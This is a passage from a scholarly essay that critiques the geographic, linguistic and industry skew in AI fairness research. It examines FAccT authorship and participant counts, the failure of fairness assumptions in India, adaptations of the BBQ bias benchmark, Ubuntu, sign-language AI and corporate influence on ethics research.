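*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021), one of the most cited criticisms of Western fairness research, counts as American by affiliation. Its five authors wrote it at Google Research in Mountain View, California, but three of them are Indian, and the lead author had worked with marginalised Indian communities for nearly 15 years. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) counts as British because all four authors worked for Nokia Bell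 Labs in the United Kingdom, though they come from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy. The 58.3 per cent is therefore the share of papers led from American institutions, and an unknown number of their authors grew up elsewhere.

Counting nationalities would be of limited help, because an Indian researcher doesn't necessarily know what it is like to be a Dalit, a member of the communities that the caste order treats as lowest. Interviewees in a study by Sambasivan and colleagues described India's AI engineers as mostly men from privileged classes and castes, far removed from the communities their systems affect. One spoke of "Silicon Valley Brahmins" who do not question the social order they grew up in. The study's five authors say they also come from privileged class or caste backgrounds.

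Tint uses affiliation partly because nationality is hard to find, but also because a university's location affects which laboratories, projects and funding a researcher has access to. Location also affects which participants she can recruit. In an earlier count of papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, 81 per cent studied people in the country of the authors' own institution. An Indian researcher in California may understand caste far better than her colleagues and still find Californians easiest to recruit.

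### Whose lives supply the data

Septiandri and colleagues examined how far FAccT papers relied on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. They reviewed all 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 and found 128 that used data about people whose number and country they could establish. Of these, 84 per cent drew only on people in Western countries and 63 per cent only on people in the United States. Nine papers, or 7 per cent, drew only on people outside the West.

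They also report that 93.6 per cent of all participants were American, but they counted a dataset's participants again each time another paper used it. The Adult dataset, which comes from a national survey of Americans' incomes, appears in 23 papers, and a dataset on American defendants' risk of reoffending appears in 21. The figure therefore reflects how often researchers reuse the same American datasets more than how many people they studied.

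Researchers working in many different countries can still end up studying the same few populations if they rely on existing datasets. Ninety of the 128 papers used only such datasets. A researcher in Dhaka who uses the Adult dataset, for example, is studying Americans. Septiandri and colleagues found no significant link between the number of countries a paper's authors worked in and how educated, rich or democratic the countries they studied were, but with only 128 papers they could easily have missed one. In the larger CHI collection of 1,076 papers, teams spread over several countries were less likely to study only Westerners.

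These figures stop in 2022. A later paper, *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024), covers the same years at a conference on social media research, where 37 per cent of papers studied only Western countries and 27 per cent studied only the United States. It compares that 27 per cent with FAccT's 93.6 per cent, which is a share of participants, not papers. The comparable share of FAccT papers is 63 per cent, which is still much higher.

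### Which assumptions failed in India

A definition of fairness written in Boston from data about Americans could still be a good one for Bengaluru, but someone has to examine its assumptions to find out.

Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, lawyers, activists and others who had worked with marginalised communities or on social justice for 10 to 30 years. Two-thirds were based in India. The team also read policy documents and news reports about Indian AI systems.

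Fairness tests usually assume that each record in a dataset describes one person. The interviewees explained that this often fails in India because women borrow phones from relatives, people change numbers or carry several SIM cards, and a male head of household may answer a survey for his wife. About half the population had no internet access at the time. Popular lending apps treated calling one's parents every day, having more than 58 contacts or playing car-racing games as a sign of good credit. One interviewee had found women borrowing and repaying in the names of male relatives because they expected the scoring to be biased against women. An auditor comparing women with men in such records would count these women as men.

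Most fairness research examined race and gender but left out caste and the religious divisions that matter in India. Even where a familiar category applied, the usual ways of inferring it might not work. American auditors can often infer race from a postcode because of past segregation, but many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. Surnames reveal caste more reliably, but India has no large public file of names like the one the US census provides.

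Much of the field's legal vocabulary, such as "disparate impact" and "equal opportunity", comes from American law. India's constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas for Dalits, Adivasis (Indigenous peoples) and other disadvantaged groups. The US Supreme Court has banned various quotas. A test built on American law might therefore mark a system down for applying quotas that Indian law requires.

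Legal and practical recourse also differed, and publishing an unfavourable audit score achieves little if nobody can make the operator act on it. Sambasivan and colleagues attribute the American bans and moratoria on facial recognition partly to researchers who could obtain data, journalists who examined the systems and companies that responded to complaints. Their interviewees described Indian systems whose inputs and outputs outsiders could not inspect, and complaint channels that were missing or humiliating.

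The study shows how these assumptions can fail, but it does not measure how often they lead to a wrong result in a fairness audit. The team chose interviewees for their knowledge of discrimination, and these interviewees spoke on behalf of communities whose members might have raised other complaints. Some of the causes of failure, such as shared phones, probably exist in poor American households too. If so, the designers of the standard tests overlooked poverty at least as much as India.

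Later researchers have filled in some of the missing categories. *FairI Tales* (2025) tests language models for bias about more than 80 Indian identities. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), nobody has performance data broken down by caste for any deployed system in India.

### Whose judgments the datasets match

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, looked for skew quantitatively rather than through interviews. They took 300 situations from Social Chemistry, a dataset that labels behaviour as acceptable or not, and 300 statements from a hate speech dataset. A total of 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries rated them online. The team then calculated the correlation between each group's average ratings and the original labels, with 1 being a perfect match.

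For Social Chemistry, the correlation was 0.76 for people from English-speaking countries, 0.75 for people from countries the team classed as Confucian, 0.65 for people from Protestant Europe, and 0.45 for people from Latin America. The dataset's bias therefore does not follow the division between Western and non-Western countries.

Part of the gap may be an artefact of sample size. English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 ratings, or about 28 for each situation, while Latin America supplied 281, fewer than one each. An average of 28 opinions is much less noisy than a single opinion, so it will match almost any sensible set of labels more closely. Sample size cannot explain the whole gap, because the Confucian countries supplied only 528 ratings and still matched well.

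The calculation also includes nothing about the researchers who built the datasets. Santy and colleagues point out that the labels tend to match the people originally hired to provide them, who for Social Chemistry were largely white, college-educated American women. The researchers' position could have affected the datasets through their choice of whom to hire, which would be an example of the selection thesis, but these correlations don't test that.

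### Moving a benchmark to Bangladesh

A more direct test is to check how much of one framework makes sense elsewhere. American researchers published the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, in 2022. It consists of short stories about two people, each followed by a question such as which of them did something wrong. When the story doesn't say, the correct answer is "unknown", and a language model that keeps naming the person from the stereotyped group shows bias. The researchers warned that they had designed BBQ only for English-speaking settings in the United States.

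*KoBBQ* (2023), by a Korean team, adapted BBQ by sorting its story templates into those that needed only translation, those that needed a different target group and those that did not fit Korea. *BanglaBBQ* (Gomes, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), by four authors at a university in Dhaka, did something similar for Bangladesh with 343 templates.

| Subject of the template | Translated only | American details replaced | Removed |
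|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Socio-economic status | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Physical appearance | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Age | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Gender identity | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Religion | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Race (including its combinations with gender and class), nationality, sexual orientation | 0 | 0 | 168 |
| Total | 76 | 64 | 203 |

Translation alone was enough for only 22 per cent of the templates, and the authors removed 59 per cent. The losses were very uneven, as nine out of ten templates survived in the subjects the authors kept, apart from religion. Most of the changes in those subjects were small, such as replacing Walmart with a Bangladeshi supermarket chain. One template linked beards with poverty, and the authors dropped it because a beard can be a sign of faith in Bangladesh.

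The figure of 203 also overstates how much failed to transfer. Gomes and colleagues removed the templates on sexual orientation because they wanted the communities concerned to lead that work, and did not claim that the prejudices were absent from Bangladesh. In the Philippines, *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) adapted BBQ's material on gender and sexual orientation. Transfer can also be difficult within the West, since *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) had to replace American references for Spain.

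Irrelevant questions waste an auditor's time, but missing ones are worse because they can hide a system's bias. Gomes and colleagues wrote 466 new templates on prejudices that BBQ leaves out, for instance against divorced women or people from particular districts. They kept the 372 that at least two of three Bangladeshi students recognised and that the students rated as describing a common enough attitude. On a scale where 0 means no lean towards the stereotype, the small language model Qwen3-8B scored 0.29 on the new templates in English and 0.11 on the adapted American ones, so an audit using only the adapted templates would have missed much of the bias. In Bangla, however, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.21 and 0.18, and the two sets differ in design as well as subject.

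*PakBBQ* (2025), a bias test for Pakistan, also reports the worst results on newly written local items, where models answered between 49 and 68 per cent correctly. It concludes that a bias test for another culture needs new categories as well as a translation.

### What may hold everywhere

These findings are compatible with some principles of fairness holding everywhere. The failures in India were mostly in the list of groups, the assumptions about data and the institutions that were supposed to act on the results. When Sambasivan and colleagues object that models serve middle-class men better than Dalits or women, they appeal to an idea that an American fairness researcher would readily accept. They would probably reply that the field's idea of justice is also local. The field often draws on the American philosopher John Rawls, whom they contrast with B. R. Ambedkar, the leader of India's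 anti-caste movement, who gave priority to undoing caste inequality. Still, refusing someone a loan because of her caste is wrong in both traditions.

Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, asked 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States to choose among four definitions of fairness, including the two from the loan example, for decisions about hiring and awards. Respondents' country affected their first choice more than their sex or religion did. Americans and Japanese most often wanted equal chances for the qualified members of each group, and the French most often wanted equal numbers from each group. The team had expected France to resemble the United States and Japan to resemble China, but Japan was closer to the United States than France was. People disagreed much less about which definitions were acceptable.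 When they rated each one separately, most of the definitions were acceptable on average in all four countries.

The survey is weak evidence either way. The team analysed only people who answered at least half of eight comprehension questions correctly, which left 1,533 of the 4,000, including only 241 in France. Equal numbers is also the easiest definition to understand, so the French result may partly reflect confusion. In the English questionnaire printed with the paper, the explanation of equal ratios repeats the explanation of equal numbers word for word. If respondents saw that version, some were choosing between two definitions that looked the same. The team also assumed that "fair" means the same thing in four languages.

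Some stereotypes are shared across languages. *MBBQ* (2024) excluded the BBQ templates on race, religion and nationality, where stereotypes vary most, and had native speakers of Dutch, Spanish and Turkish check the rest. Enough of those templates described stereotypes common to all the languages to make a usable test.

Methods seem to transfer between countries most easily. The Korean, Pakistani, Filipino and Bangladeshi tests all keep BBQ's basic design. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes a fairness framework based on how American courts review discrimination, and extends it to India. The main changes are adding caste to the list of characteristics and treating reservations as grounds for requiring equal outcomes between groups.

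Adding the local groups to the list assumes that people belong to stable groups and that an auditor may safely record which. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (2026), a study of image generators, argues that fixed labels such as "upper caste" are partly a colonial construction, and that caste in practice is a relation between people. It also warns that datasets built to make systems fair to lower castes could lead to further discrimination. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* raises a similar worry about recording individuals' caste for an audit. The assumption can also fail in the West. Sasaki and colleagues did not ask their French respondents about ethnicity because they understood French law to forbid it.

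### Telling a transferable framework from a parochial one

The Bangladeshi study has no control group. Four people in Dhaka rejected 203 of the 343 templates for their test, but nobody knows how many a second American team would have rejected. Americans in rural Texas might find some of them as foreign as Bangladeshis do. The study therefore can't show how many of the rejections were due to the difference in country.

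The loan app test with teams from several countries would have the same problem unless it included at least two teams from the framework's home country, working separately. If those two teams differed from each other as much as either differed from a team in Kenya, the framework would be incomplete but not parochial. If they agreed and both missed the rule that all five women must pass, that would be good evidence of a shared blind spot.

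To separate the effect of affiliation from that of origin, the organisers would also need Kenyans who work in Europe and Europeans who have worked in Kenya for years. If the Kenyans in Europe noticed the same things as the team in Kenya, counts by affiliation would exaggerate the problem. If they noticed only what their European colleagues noticed, the more likely cause of the difference would be where they work or the training they received there.

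Afterwards, the organisers would have to check every disagreement against what happened to the borrowers. A harm that only one team listed might be real or a guess that the records contradict. A framework is transferable to the extent that, without local additions, it finds the harms that occur in the new place, and one that does so for loans may still fail for hate speech. The records could not settle disagreements about values, such as how much privacy matters, so the experiment could not show that either team was parochial on those questions.

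## Language and the meaning of ethical terms

Teams testing a framework in several countries would have to ask borrowers about harm, fairness and privacy. Many borrowers in Kenya would answer in Swahili, Kikuyu or Luo. If the words in those languages don't mean the same as the English ones, two teams could report different views of fairness because they had asked different questions.

### Where language enters a study

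Language can affect a study at several stages, and a team that handles one stage well may handle another badly. A researcher who reads only English begins with only the literature available in English. If she collects guidelines to compare, the language of her search determines which countries appear in the collection. The team must also word its interview questions and choose a language for its written material. Das and colleagues, for instance, translated their written material into Bengali, although the Chakma have their own language. An interpreter who turns "she was ashamed in front of us" into "her privacy was violated" gives the team a concept that the speaker didn't use. And if the team publishes only in English, a participant who can't read English may never find out that it misreported her.

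The effect of the search language is the easiest to see, because authors usually report which language they searched in. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, asked whether African governments' AI strategies contain a distinctively African ethics. The study covers the only five national strategies published in English, those of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Algeria and Senegal had published theirs only in French. Yilma found nothing distinctively African in four of the five. The partial exception was the strategy of Benin, whose official language is French. It lists solidarity, peace and the planet among its key concepts. One case proves little, but it is a reason to read the French strategies before concluding that African governments have left out a distinctively African ethics.

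Yilma also notes that recent surveys of the world's AI ethics guidelines found none from Africa. This could be because nobody there had written any, or because the searches missed them. Adding search terms may not help. In a review of literature on the ethics of information systems in Africa, Kroeze added two more English terms, "Africanisation" and "decolonisation", to a search and gained five useful results in one computing library, one in another and none in a third.

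### Five terms in ten countries

In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) studied how the meaning of ethical terms changes between countries. They identified 62 people who knew both AI and a particular culture well. Seventeen agreed to take part, and 14 completed an interview of 45 to 60 minutes over Zoom. Three were from Bangladesh, two each from New Zealand and Nigeria, and one each from France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, the United States and Zambia. The interviewers asked each person to define five terms from the researchers' own earlier review of guidelines (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) "based on your cultural context". They then asked open questions about other values, the risks and benefits of AI, and how to govern it.

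Participants described privacy as something that families and communities negotiate together. One complained that privacy laws recognise only individuals, whereas "from our perspective, privacy includes the collective". Participants understood transparency more as a basis for trust than as technical disclosure, and this trust requires that people can question a decision and trace how it was made. In one example, farmers became uneasy about sharing their data after they asked how a system knew it was going to rain and nobody could tell them. Participants judged fairness more by whether people had access to a system, appeared in its data and had a say in its design than by whether outcomes were equal. They also named values missing from the list, including respect, community and collective well-being.

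Oguine and colleagues use the term "translation gap" for the difference between what a principle's writers intended and what people elsewhere take it to mean. Some of their examples may not involve a difference in meaning. An American farmer who got no answer about the rain might also stop sharing data. A researcher in Boston could agree that a service is unfair if poor people can't reach it, but never think to say so because everyone she knows has electricity. Privacy is the most likely example of a real difference in meaning, because the participants disagreed with the guidelines about who holds the right to it.

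To show a gap, the study would also need to establish what Western experts mean by the same words. It had one American and one French participant, and neither is among the five people whose attributed quotations illustrate the terms. Asking participants to define each term by cultural context also invited them to look for differences. Because the researchers asked about the fixed terms first, nobody can tell whether participants would have raised privacy without prompting. The researchers could easily have asked the open questions first.

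The participants were experts, most of them in AI or in how people use computers, so they had probably read the same English-language criticism of Western ethics as the interviewers. A Nigerian researcher's definition of privacy may come more from that literature than from her neighbours. Seven of the ten countries had only one participant, so differences between those countries cannot be distinguished from differences between individuals. Oguine and colleagues accept that their participants do not represent whole cultures, and recommend studying non-experts.

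Two gaps in the reporting matter more. A central quotation about privacy, which says of Māori culture that "we talk about us, rather than I", is attributed to a participant listed under Bangladesh. Either the label is wrong or someone from Bangladesh was describing Māori life, and the quotation would be very different evidence in each case. The paper also never states which language the interviews were in, or mentions interpreters or translation. If everyone spoke English, the study shows how professionals in ten countries define English words. If some didn't, someone chose equivalents for the five terms, and that choice may have produced some of the differences. The study is therefore a good source of hypotheses, particularly about group privacy, but weak evidence about what people in any of the ten countries believe.

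### Ubuntu as a borrowed concept

Researchers who want an alternative to individualistic frameworks often turn to Ubuntu, an ethical outlook associated with southern Africa in which people become fully human through their relationships. Its usual summary is the Zulu maxim *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, or "a person is a person through other persons". *Practices and discourses of ubuntu*, an article about disability, gives another reading, in which a human being is human through "the otherness of" other human beings. This shifts the emphasis from belonging to respect for people who are different. Someone who knew only the usual translation might not realise that the maxim can also protect a person who doesn't fit in.

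Sabelo Mhlambi made an often-cited case for using Ubuntu to govern AI. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Mhlambi regards the harms of automated decisions as violations of a personhood that depends on relationships. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that people sustain this personhood through how they treat their community, and can lose and regain it, whereas rationality is a quality an individual simply has. The standards for that treatment are social progress, social harmony and human dignity. The Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020) quotes Mhlambi as saying that building AI this way "will be slow", because looking for consensus takes time. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), Mhlambi and Tiribelli used Ubuntu to rethink the principle of autonomy in relational terms.

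The philosopher Thaddeus Metz works from particular cases. In a chapter of Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), Metz draws on sub-Saharan thought for four objections to programming machines to maximise total well-being:

- Every person has a dignity, so a self-driving car may not run down a pedestrian to get two dying passengers to hospital.
- Peoples have rights as groups, so an automated weapon should help a small people resist enslavement even if a larger number of outsiders would profit from its labour.
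- Family comes first, so a household robot should save its owner's mother before a visitor.
- People may sacrifice themselves for others, even when this lowers the total.

The chapter makes these arguments without using the word Ubuntu, but the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a talk in which Metz presents Ubuntu as a moral theory about harmonious relationships. Metz is not a relativist, and thinks that most people in a society can be wrong about morality. Metz uses African ideas because any long-standing tradition probably has some insight to offer outsiders.

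Ubuntu has a small part in Abeba Birhane's work on relational ethics, though other scholars often cite that work in discussions of Ubuntu. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2022) lists it as one of several traditions that put relationships first, including Black feminist thought and complexity science. The resulting ethics rests mainly on Black feminism and on a theory of cognition as active engagement with the world. Birhane wants designers to start with the people an algorithm harms most and to ask what the system is for before trying to remove bias from its data.

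These accounts could lead to different advice about a savings-group member who has defaulted. If personhood depends on how she treats the community, defaulting might lower her standing, and reading out her name might be a way of urging her to return to good standing. Metz starts from the dignity every person has, which limits what the group may do to her even if everyone else would benefit. Birhane would begin with the woman's own account of how the default and the app had affected her. Mhlambi and Metz may be closer than this suggests, since Mhlambi also includes human dignity among his standards.

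Short summaries of Ubuntu omit most of this. Boston University's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*, which announces a talk by Mhlambi, describes Ubuntu as a "pan-African philosophy" that puts the community's good before self-interest. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) calls it a "culture/language". Applied to the defaulter, the slogan about community just means that the group's interests override that person's. It leaves out the limits on what a group may do to one person, and gives the European team no reason to ask who speaks for the group.

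African feminists have asked who speaks for the group. De Vries (2024) reports in *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* that they warn the emphasis on community has helped to preserve patriarchy. Ubuntu's advocates disagree about the status of the individual within the community, and about whether animals and future people have moral standing. De Vries, who works in South Africa, objects that scholars in several fields, including AI ethics, treat Ubuntu as a settled formula. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article on AI in African health care, avoids this by presenting Ubuntu as a family of theories that African scholars debate, rather than as what Africans "really believe".

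*Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a blog post from Afrika Techno Policy, says that many AI ethics papers list problems such as bias, introduce Ubuntu as the remedy and praise care and solidarity, but don't show what anyone should do differently. According to the post, work on privacy and consent has more substance. Suppose a woman in one of the five-member borrowing groups lets the app read her phone records. Her consent would usually be considered sufficient, but on a relational view it isn't, because the records also reveal her calls to the four women who guarantee her debt, and the app might use those calls to score them. Here the borrowed concept would change the guidance, because the European team would have to design a way for the five to decide together.

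It is less clear that guidance for Kenya should call this Ubuntu. Yilma considers the concept too vague to guide design and too regional to count as pan-African, and points out that South Africa left it out of its final constitution. *The Made-in-Africa Evaluation framework* describes similar values under various names across southern, eastern and central Africa, and says that many people still live by them, particularly in rural areas. Constitutions and government strategies are poor evidence about village life. Vagueness doesn't rule out the term either, since "fairness" is vague enough to cover both definitions in the loan example. Even so, the team should ask members of a Luo-speaking group what they call their obligations to one another before using a Zulu word for those obligations.

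### Sign languages and researchers who do not sign

According to *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (Desai, De Meulder and colleagues, 2024), hearing people who do not sign lead most research on AI for sign languages. All five authors are deaf or hard of hearing. They formed the team this way so that they could discuss the field's biases without having to be careful about what they said around hearing colleagues.

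They searched a preprint server for computer science papers posted between January 2021 and November 2023 that mentioned sign language, and found 222. They kept papers about systems that take signing as input, and excluded reviews, theses and anything not in English. For 2021 and 2022 they also excluded unpublished work. This left 101 papers, in which they identified four biases.

| Bias | What the review found |
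|---|---|
| Purpose | 64 papers were mainly about overcoming communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society |
| Data | 41 of the 60 papers on continuous signing used datasets recorded only from interpreters |
| Labels | 51 papers relied on glosses, which are written words standing for signs |
| Models | 34 papers used software that tracks the body's joints and that its makers had not trained on sign language |

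Desai and colleagues object that researchers treat sign languages as a means of access to speech and neglect them as languages in their own right, though they do not deny that communication barriers exist. Most interpreters are hearing, and deaf viewers sometimes struggle to follow them in the kind of broadcasts that supply the data. Some joint-tracking systems discard facial expressions, which are part of the grammar of sign languages. In one American dataset, the gloss PRESENT stands for both the sign meaning a gift and the sign meaning the current time.

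The PRESENT error is good evidence that lacking the language matters, because a fluent signer would see two different signs. The cause of the wider pattern is less certain. Desai and colleagues attribute it largely to the researchers' position, but they do not report which of the 101 papers had authors who sign, so they cannot compare those papers with the rest. A team of signers might have used the same broadcasts because large collections of signing are scarce.

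Two of the five had also worked on ASL Citizen, a dataset that gives separate labels to BOW the hair ornament and BOW the weapon, and so avoids the problem with PRESENT. However, contributors were asked to copy a model signer's version of each sign even when they might have used another, which hides variation among deaf people. Desai and colleagues now criticise this work themselves, and say that being deaf does not make them immune to the field's biases.

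Little seems to have changed by the following year. According to *Deaf in AI* (2025), people without disabilities, many of whom do not sign, still dominate the field. Its author reports often being the only disabled researcher in large projects on AI and disability, but acknowledges that calls for better practice have helped some individuals. The article relies on the same review of 101 papers, so it adds testimony but no new measurement. Repeating the review on papers published since 2024 and recording which teams included signers would show whether the field has improved and whether signers' papers differ from the rest.

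### When translation is good enough

None of this shows that outsiders cannot understand a community's concepts. People learn second languages, and a speaker can usually explain in a paragraph a concept that no single English word covers. Anyone who describes in English how Māori ideas of privacy differ from English ones has already translated them. Readers can follow Metz's cases without knowing Zulu, and Metz expects many readers outside Africa to agree.

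However, a paragraph contains only what its author thought to include, and even a fluent speaker can miss meanings. Ménard spoke her Sierra Leonean interviewees' language and still had to ask others what some remarks meant. How much checking a study needs depends on its research question.

In back-translation, one person translates a questionnaire and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back so that the team can compare the two versions. This is usually enough for concrete questions, such as how many loans a woman received last year, and would probably also catch slips like the repeated explanation in Sasaki and colleagues' fairness survey. It is less reliable for ethical terms. For example, the Swahili word *haki* can mean justice or a right. If both translators learned it as the equivalent of "fairness", the back-translation will match the original, but a borrower may think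 the team is asking whether she is entitled to a loan.

A bilingual co-author could notice this if she knows how borrowers talk and joins before the team settles its questions. Desai and colleagues say that hearing teams often approach a deaf researcher after doing the work, sometimes just before writing it up. By then she can correct a label but not the choice of dataset. One signer could have separated the two meanings of PRESENT, but no single co-author could settle who counts as a fluent signer, because deaf people sign differently depending on when and how they learned.

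Open questions are better when the team doesn't yet know which concepts people use. The team could ask members to describe a loan decision that upset the group, and record their words in the original language. If nobody mentions anything like privacy, the team learns something it could not have learned by asking them to define privacy. Such answers are hard to compare between countries, so the team might still need fixed questions afterwards, written in the members' own words.

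When members disagree about a concept, a good translation will preserve the disagreement. The European team could read everything written about Ubuntu in perfect translation and still not know whether a savings group may shame a member who defaults, and the members might disagree about that too.

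## Employers, funders and academic standing

Two people who grew up in the same Kenyan village and speak the same languages may still write different guidance for the loan app if one works for the lender and the other for a university. The lender decides which records its researcher can open and who reads her draft, while the university decides which publications count towards a permanent post. Institutions can shape an ethical framework through these decisions, whatever the nationality of the people they hire. But positionality statements in AI ethics papers seldom discuss industry ties.

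### Google's share of the fairness papers

Shrestha and colleagues counted institutions as well as countries across 692 fairness papers. In general fairness, Google leads with 18.6 per cent when all authors are counted, followed by Carnegie Mellon University with 11.1 per cent. When only first authors are counted, Carnegie Mellon leads with 15.8 per cent and Google has 9.6 per cent. They infer that companies join many collaborations while universities more often lead the research.

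The paper doesn't say what these are percentages of, but the institutional figures make sense only as shares among a shortlist of leading institutions. They cannot be shares of all the papers, because in the smallest subject, methods for data about networks, the University of Virginia has 75 per cent of first authors and Oxford has the other 25, yet China and Germany also have 10.5 per cent each. For general fairness, the smallest total that fits the percentages is 114 first authors, of which Google would have 11. If that total is right, Google led about 3 per cent of the 319 papers in the subject.

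The all-author figure counts people, so a paper with ten Google authors adds ten, and some of Google's drop may reflect large teams. First authorship is also a poor sign of who set the agenda, because in computer science the senior researcher is often listed last. A student listed first under a university's name may have done the work on a company's grant. The figures show that Google employees often appear on fairness papers but are less often listed first. They don't measure how much of the field Google produces or whether its involvement changed any definition of fairness.

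The totals also cover more than a decade of papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias in language models, so Google's total may partly reflect earlier years.

### Access, permission and money

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a company can influence research on its products without anybody falsifying a result. Technology companies generally bind their scientists with non-disclosure agreements and approve their papers before publication, so outsiders cannot tell what the scientists found but left out, or how many papers the companies quietly stopped. In the best-known dispute, Google dismissed the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 over a paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models, though Google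 said she had resigned. The paper was still published at FAccT and is the second most cited in Shrestha and colleagues' collection.

Funding can influence a field even when researchers remain free to write what they like. If a company supports scientists whose existing research interests suit it, they can publish more, win promotion and become editors, while equally honest colleagues with other interests run out of money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection".

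Companies also choose which data to share. In a project on teenagers' well-being run with the Center for Open Science, Meta will give four laboratories data about teenage users, but the laboratories are not allowed to ask what content the teenagers saw, so they will be unable to detect harm from particular kinds of content. The European team could face a similar restriction if the app's developers supplied every applicant's score and repayment record but not each woman's borrowing group. Even with a Kenyan co-author who knows the rule about the five members, the team could not then calculate how many women received money.

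Bak-Coleman and colleagues' evidence on statistical choices is weaker. They note that Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold in a study of benefits to well-being, whereas a collaboration on the 2020 American election applied a strict correction. Under that correction, a 2.6 per cent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform was not significant. But researchers who test many outcomes ought to apply such a correction, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone chose the method for its result.

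### An audit that the company paid for

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argue that corporate ties affect what FAccT publishes. Technology companies sponsored the conference, and at least nine members of its steering committee worked for one. Their main example is a 2021 audit of Pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants by comparing their test results with those of an employer's successful staff. The auditors worked at Northeastern University. Pymetrics paid them, gave them access to its source code and set the criteria. Four of the audit paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, and the chief executive's name came last.

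The auditors reported that the software met the "four-fifths" standard in American employment guidelines, under which every group's selection rate must be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. In the loan example, a perfect predictor would fail this test, because it would approve 80 women and 60 men, and 60 is 75 per cent of 80. Whoever chooses the test therefore has some control over the result. Young and colleagues object that the auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness and did not examine wider questions about power between workers and employers.

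The published paper disclosed the funding and the limits on its scope. FAccT's reviewers, who read submissions without authors' names, may not have known about the funding. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

Young and colleagues do not identify an error in the audit. They think it unlikely that its authors would have submitted an unfavourable one, which is plausible but cannot be tested with a single case. They cite much better evidence from medicine, where reviews have repeatedly linked company funding to results that favour the sponsor, even in rigorous trials. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) reports that there is little research on the effects of industry involvement in academic conferences.

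Their claim that FAccT "forecloses critique" now looks too strong. The conference published their paper, and in 2022 it began attaching funding disclosures to contributions. For June 2026 it accepted a study of how large AI companies influence regulation, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

Industry researchers can reply that they know things nobody else can find out. Without the agreement with Pymetrics, no outside auditor would have read the source code. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get, and they do not want a complete separation. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) compared papers at five AI conferences and found that, since 2018, those with industry authors have more often reported the details other researchers need to repeat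 the work. This is an advantage, but even a well-documented study gives readers no information about the studies a company decided against.

Academics have interests too. They need grants, citations and jobs, and a scholar known for exposing harm has a reason to keep finding it. Young and colleagues had organised a campaign about industry funding at another computing conference, which is a reason to read their case carefully. Their interest differs from that of Pymetrics, which stood to gain money from a particular audit result.

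### How common industry ties are

Recent counts cover AI in general or a neighbouring field. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences. The share that thanked a company for funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, the last year of data. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded about 51 per cent. Acknowledgements omit salaries and undeclared gifts, so the industry figures are minimums.

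Writers on industry funding of AI ethics still rely on the "Grey Hoodie" study of 2020 and 2021, though its figures do not measure AI ethics research today, and they describe its result differently. Gnewuch and colleagues report that 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common* reports that nearly 60 per cent of academics with known funding sources at four universities had taken money from big technology companies.

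In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found that 49 per cent of the papers had such ties, but only 20 per cent mentioned any. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties. The definition of a tie is broad and includes having written a paper with a company's employee. A paper also counts if just one of its authors has a tie, and only 21 per cent of the individual authors had one.

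Industry ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation than in research on how platforms work. This pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users. The team cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or supported researchers whose interests were already convenient. Either way, readers would find fewer studies of the platforms.

### Whose values and whose complaints

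Employers' influence matters more because people who build AI want different things from it than other people do. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked 743 people representative of the US population, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners to rate and rank values such as fairness and privacy. On average, the practitioners considered these values less important than the public did, and they emphasised different ones. Women and Black respondents considered them more important than other groups did.

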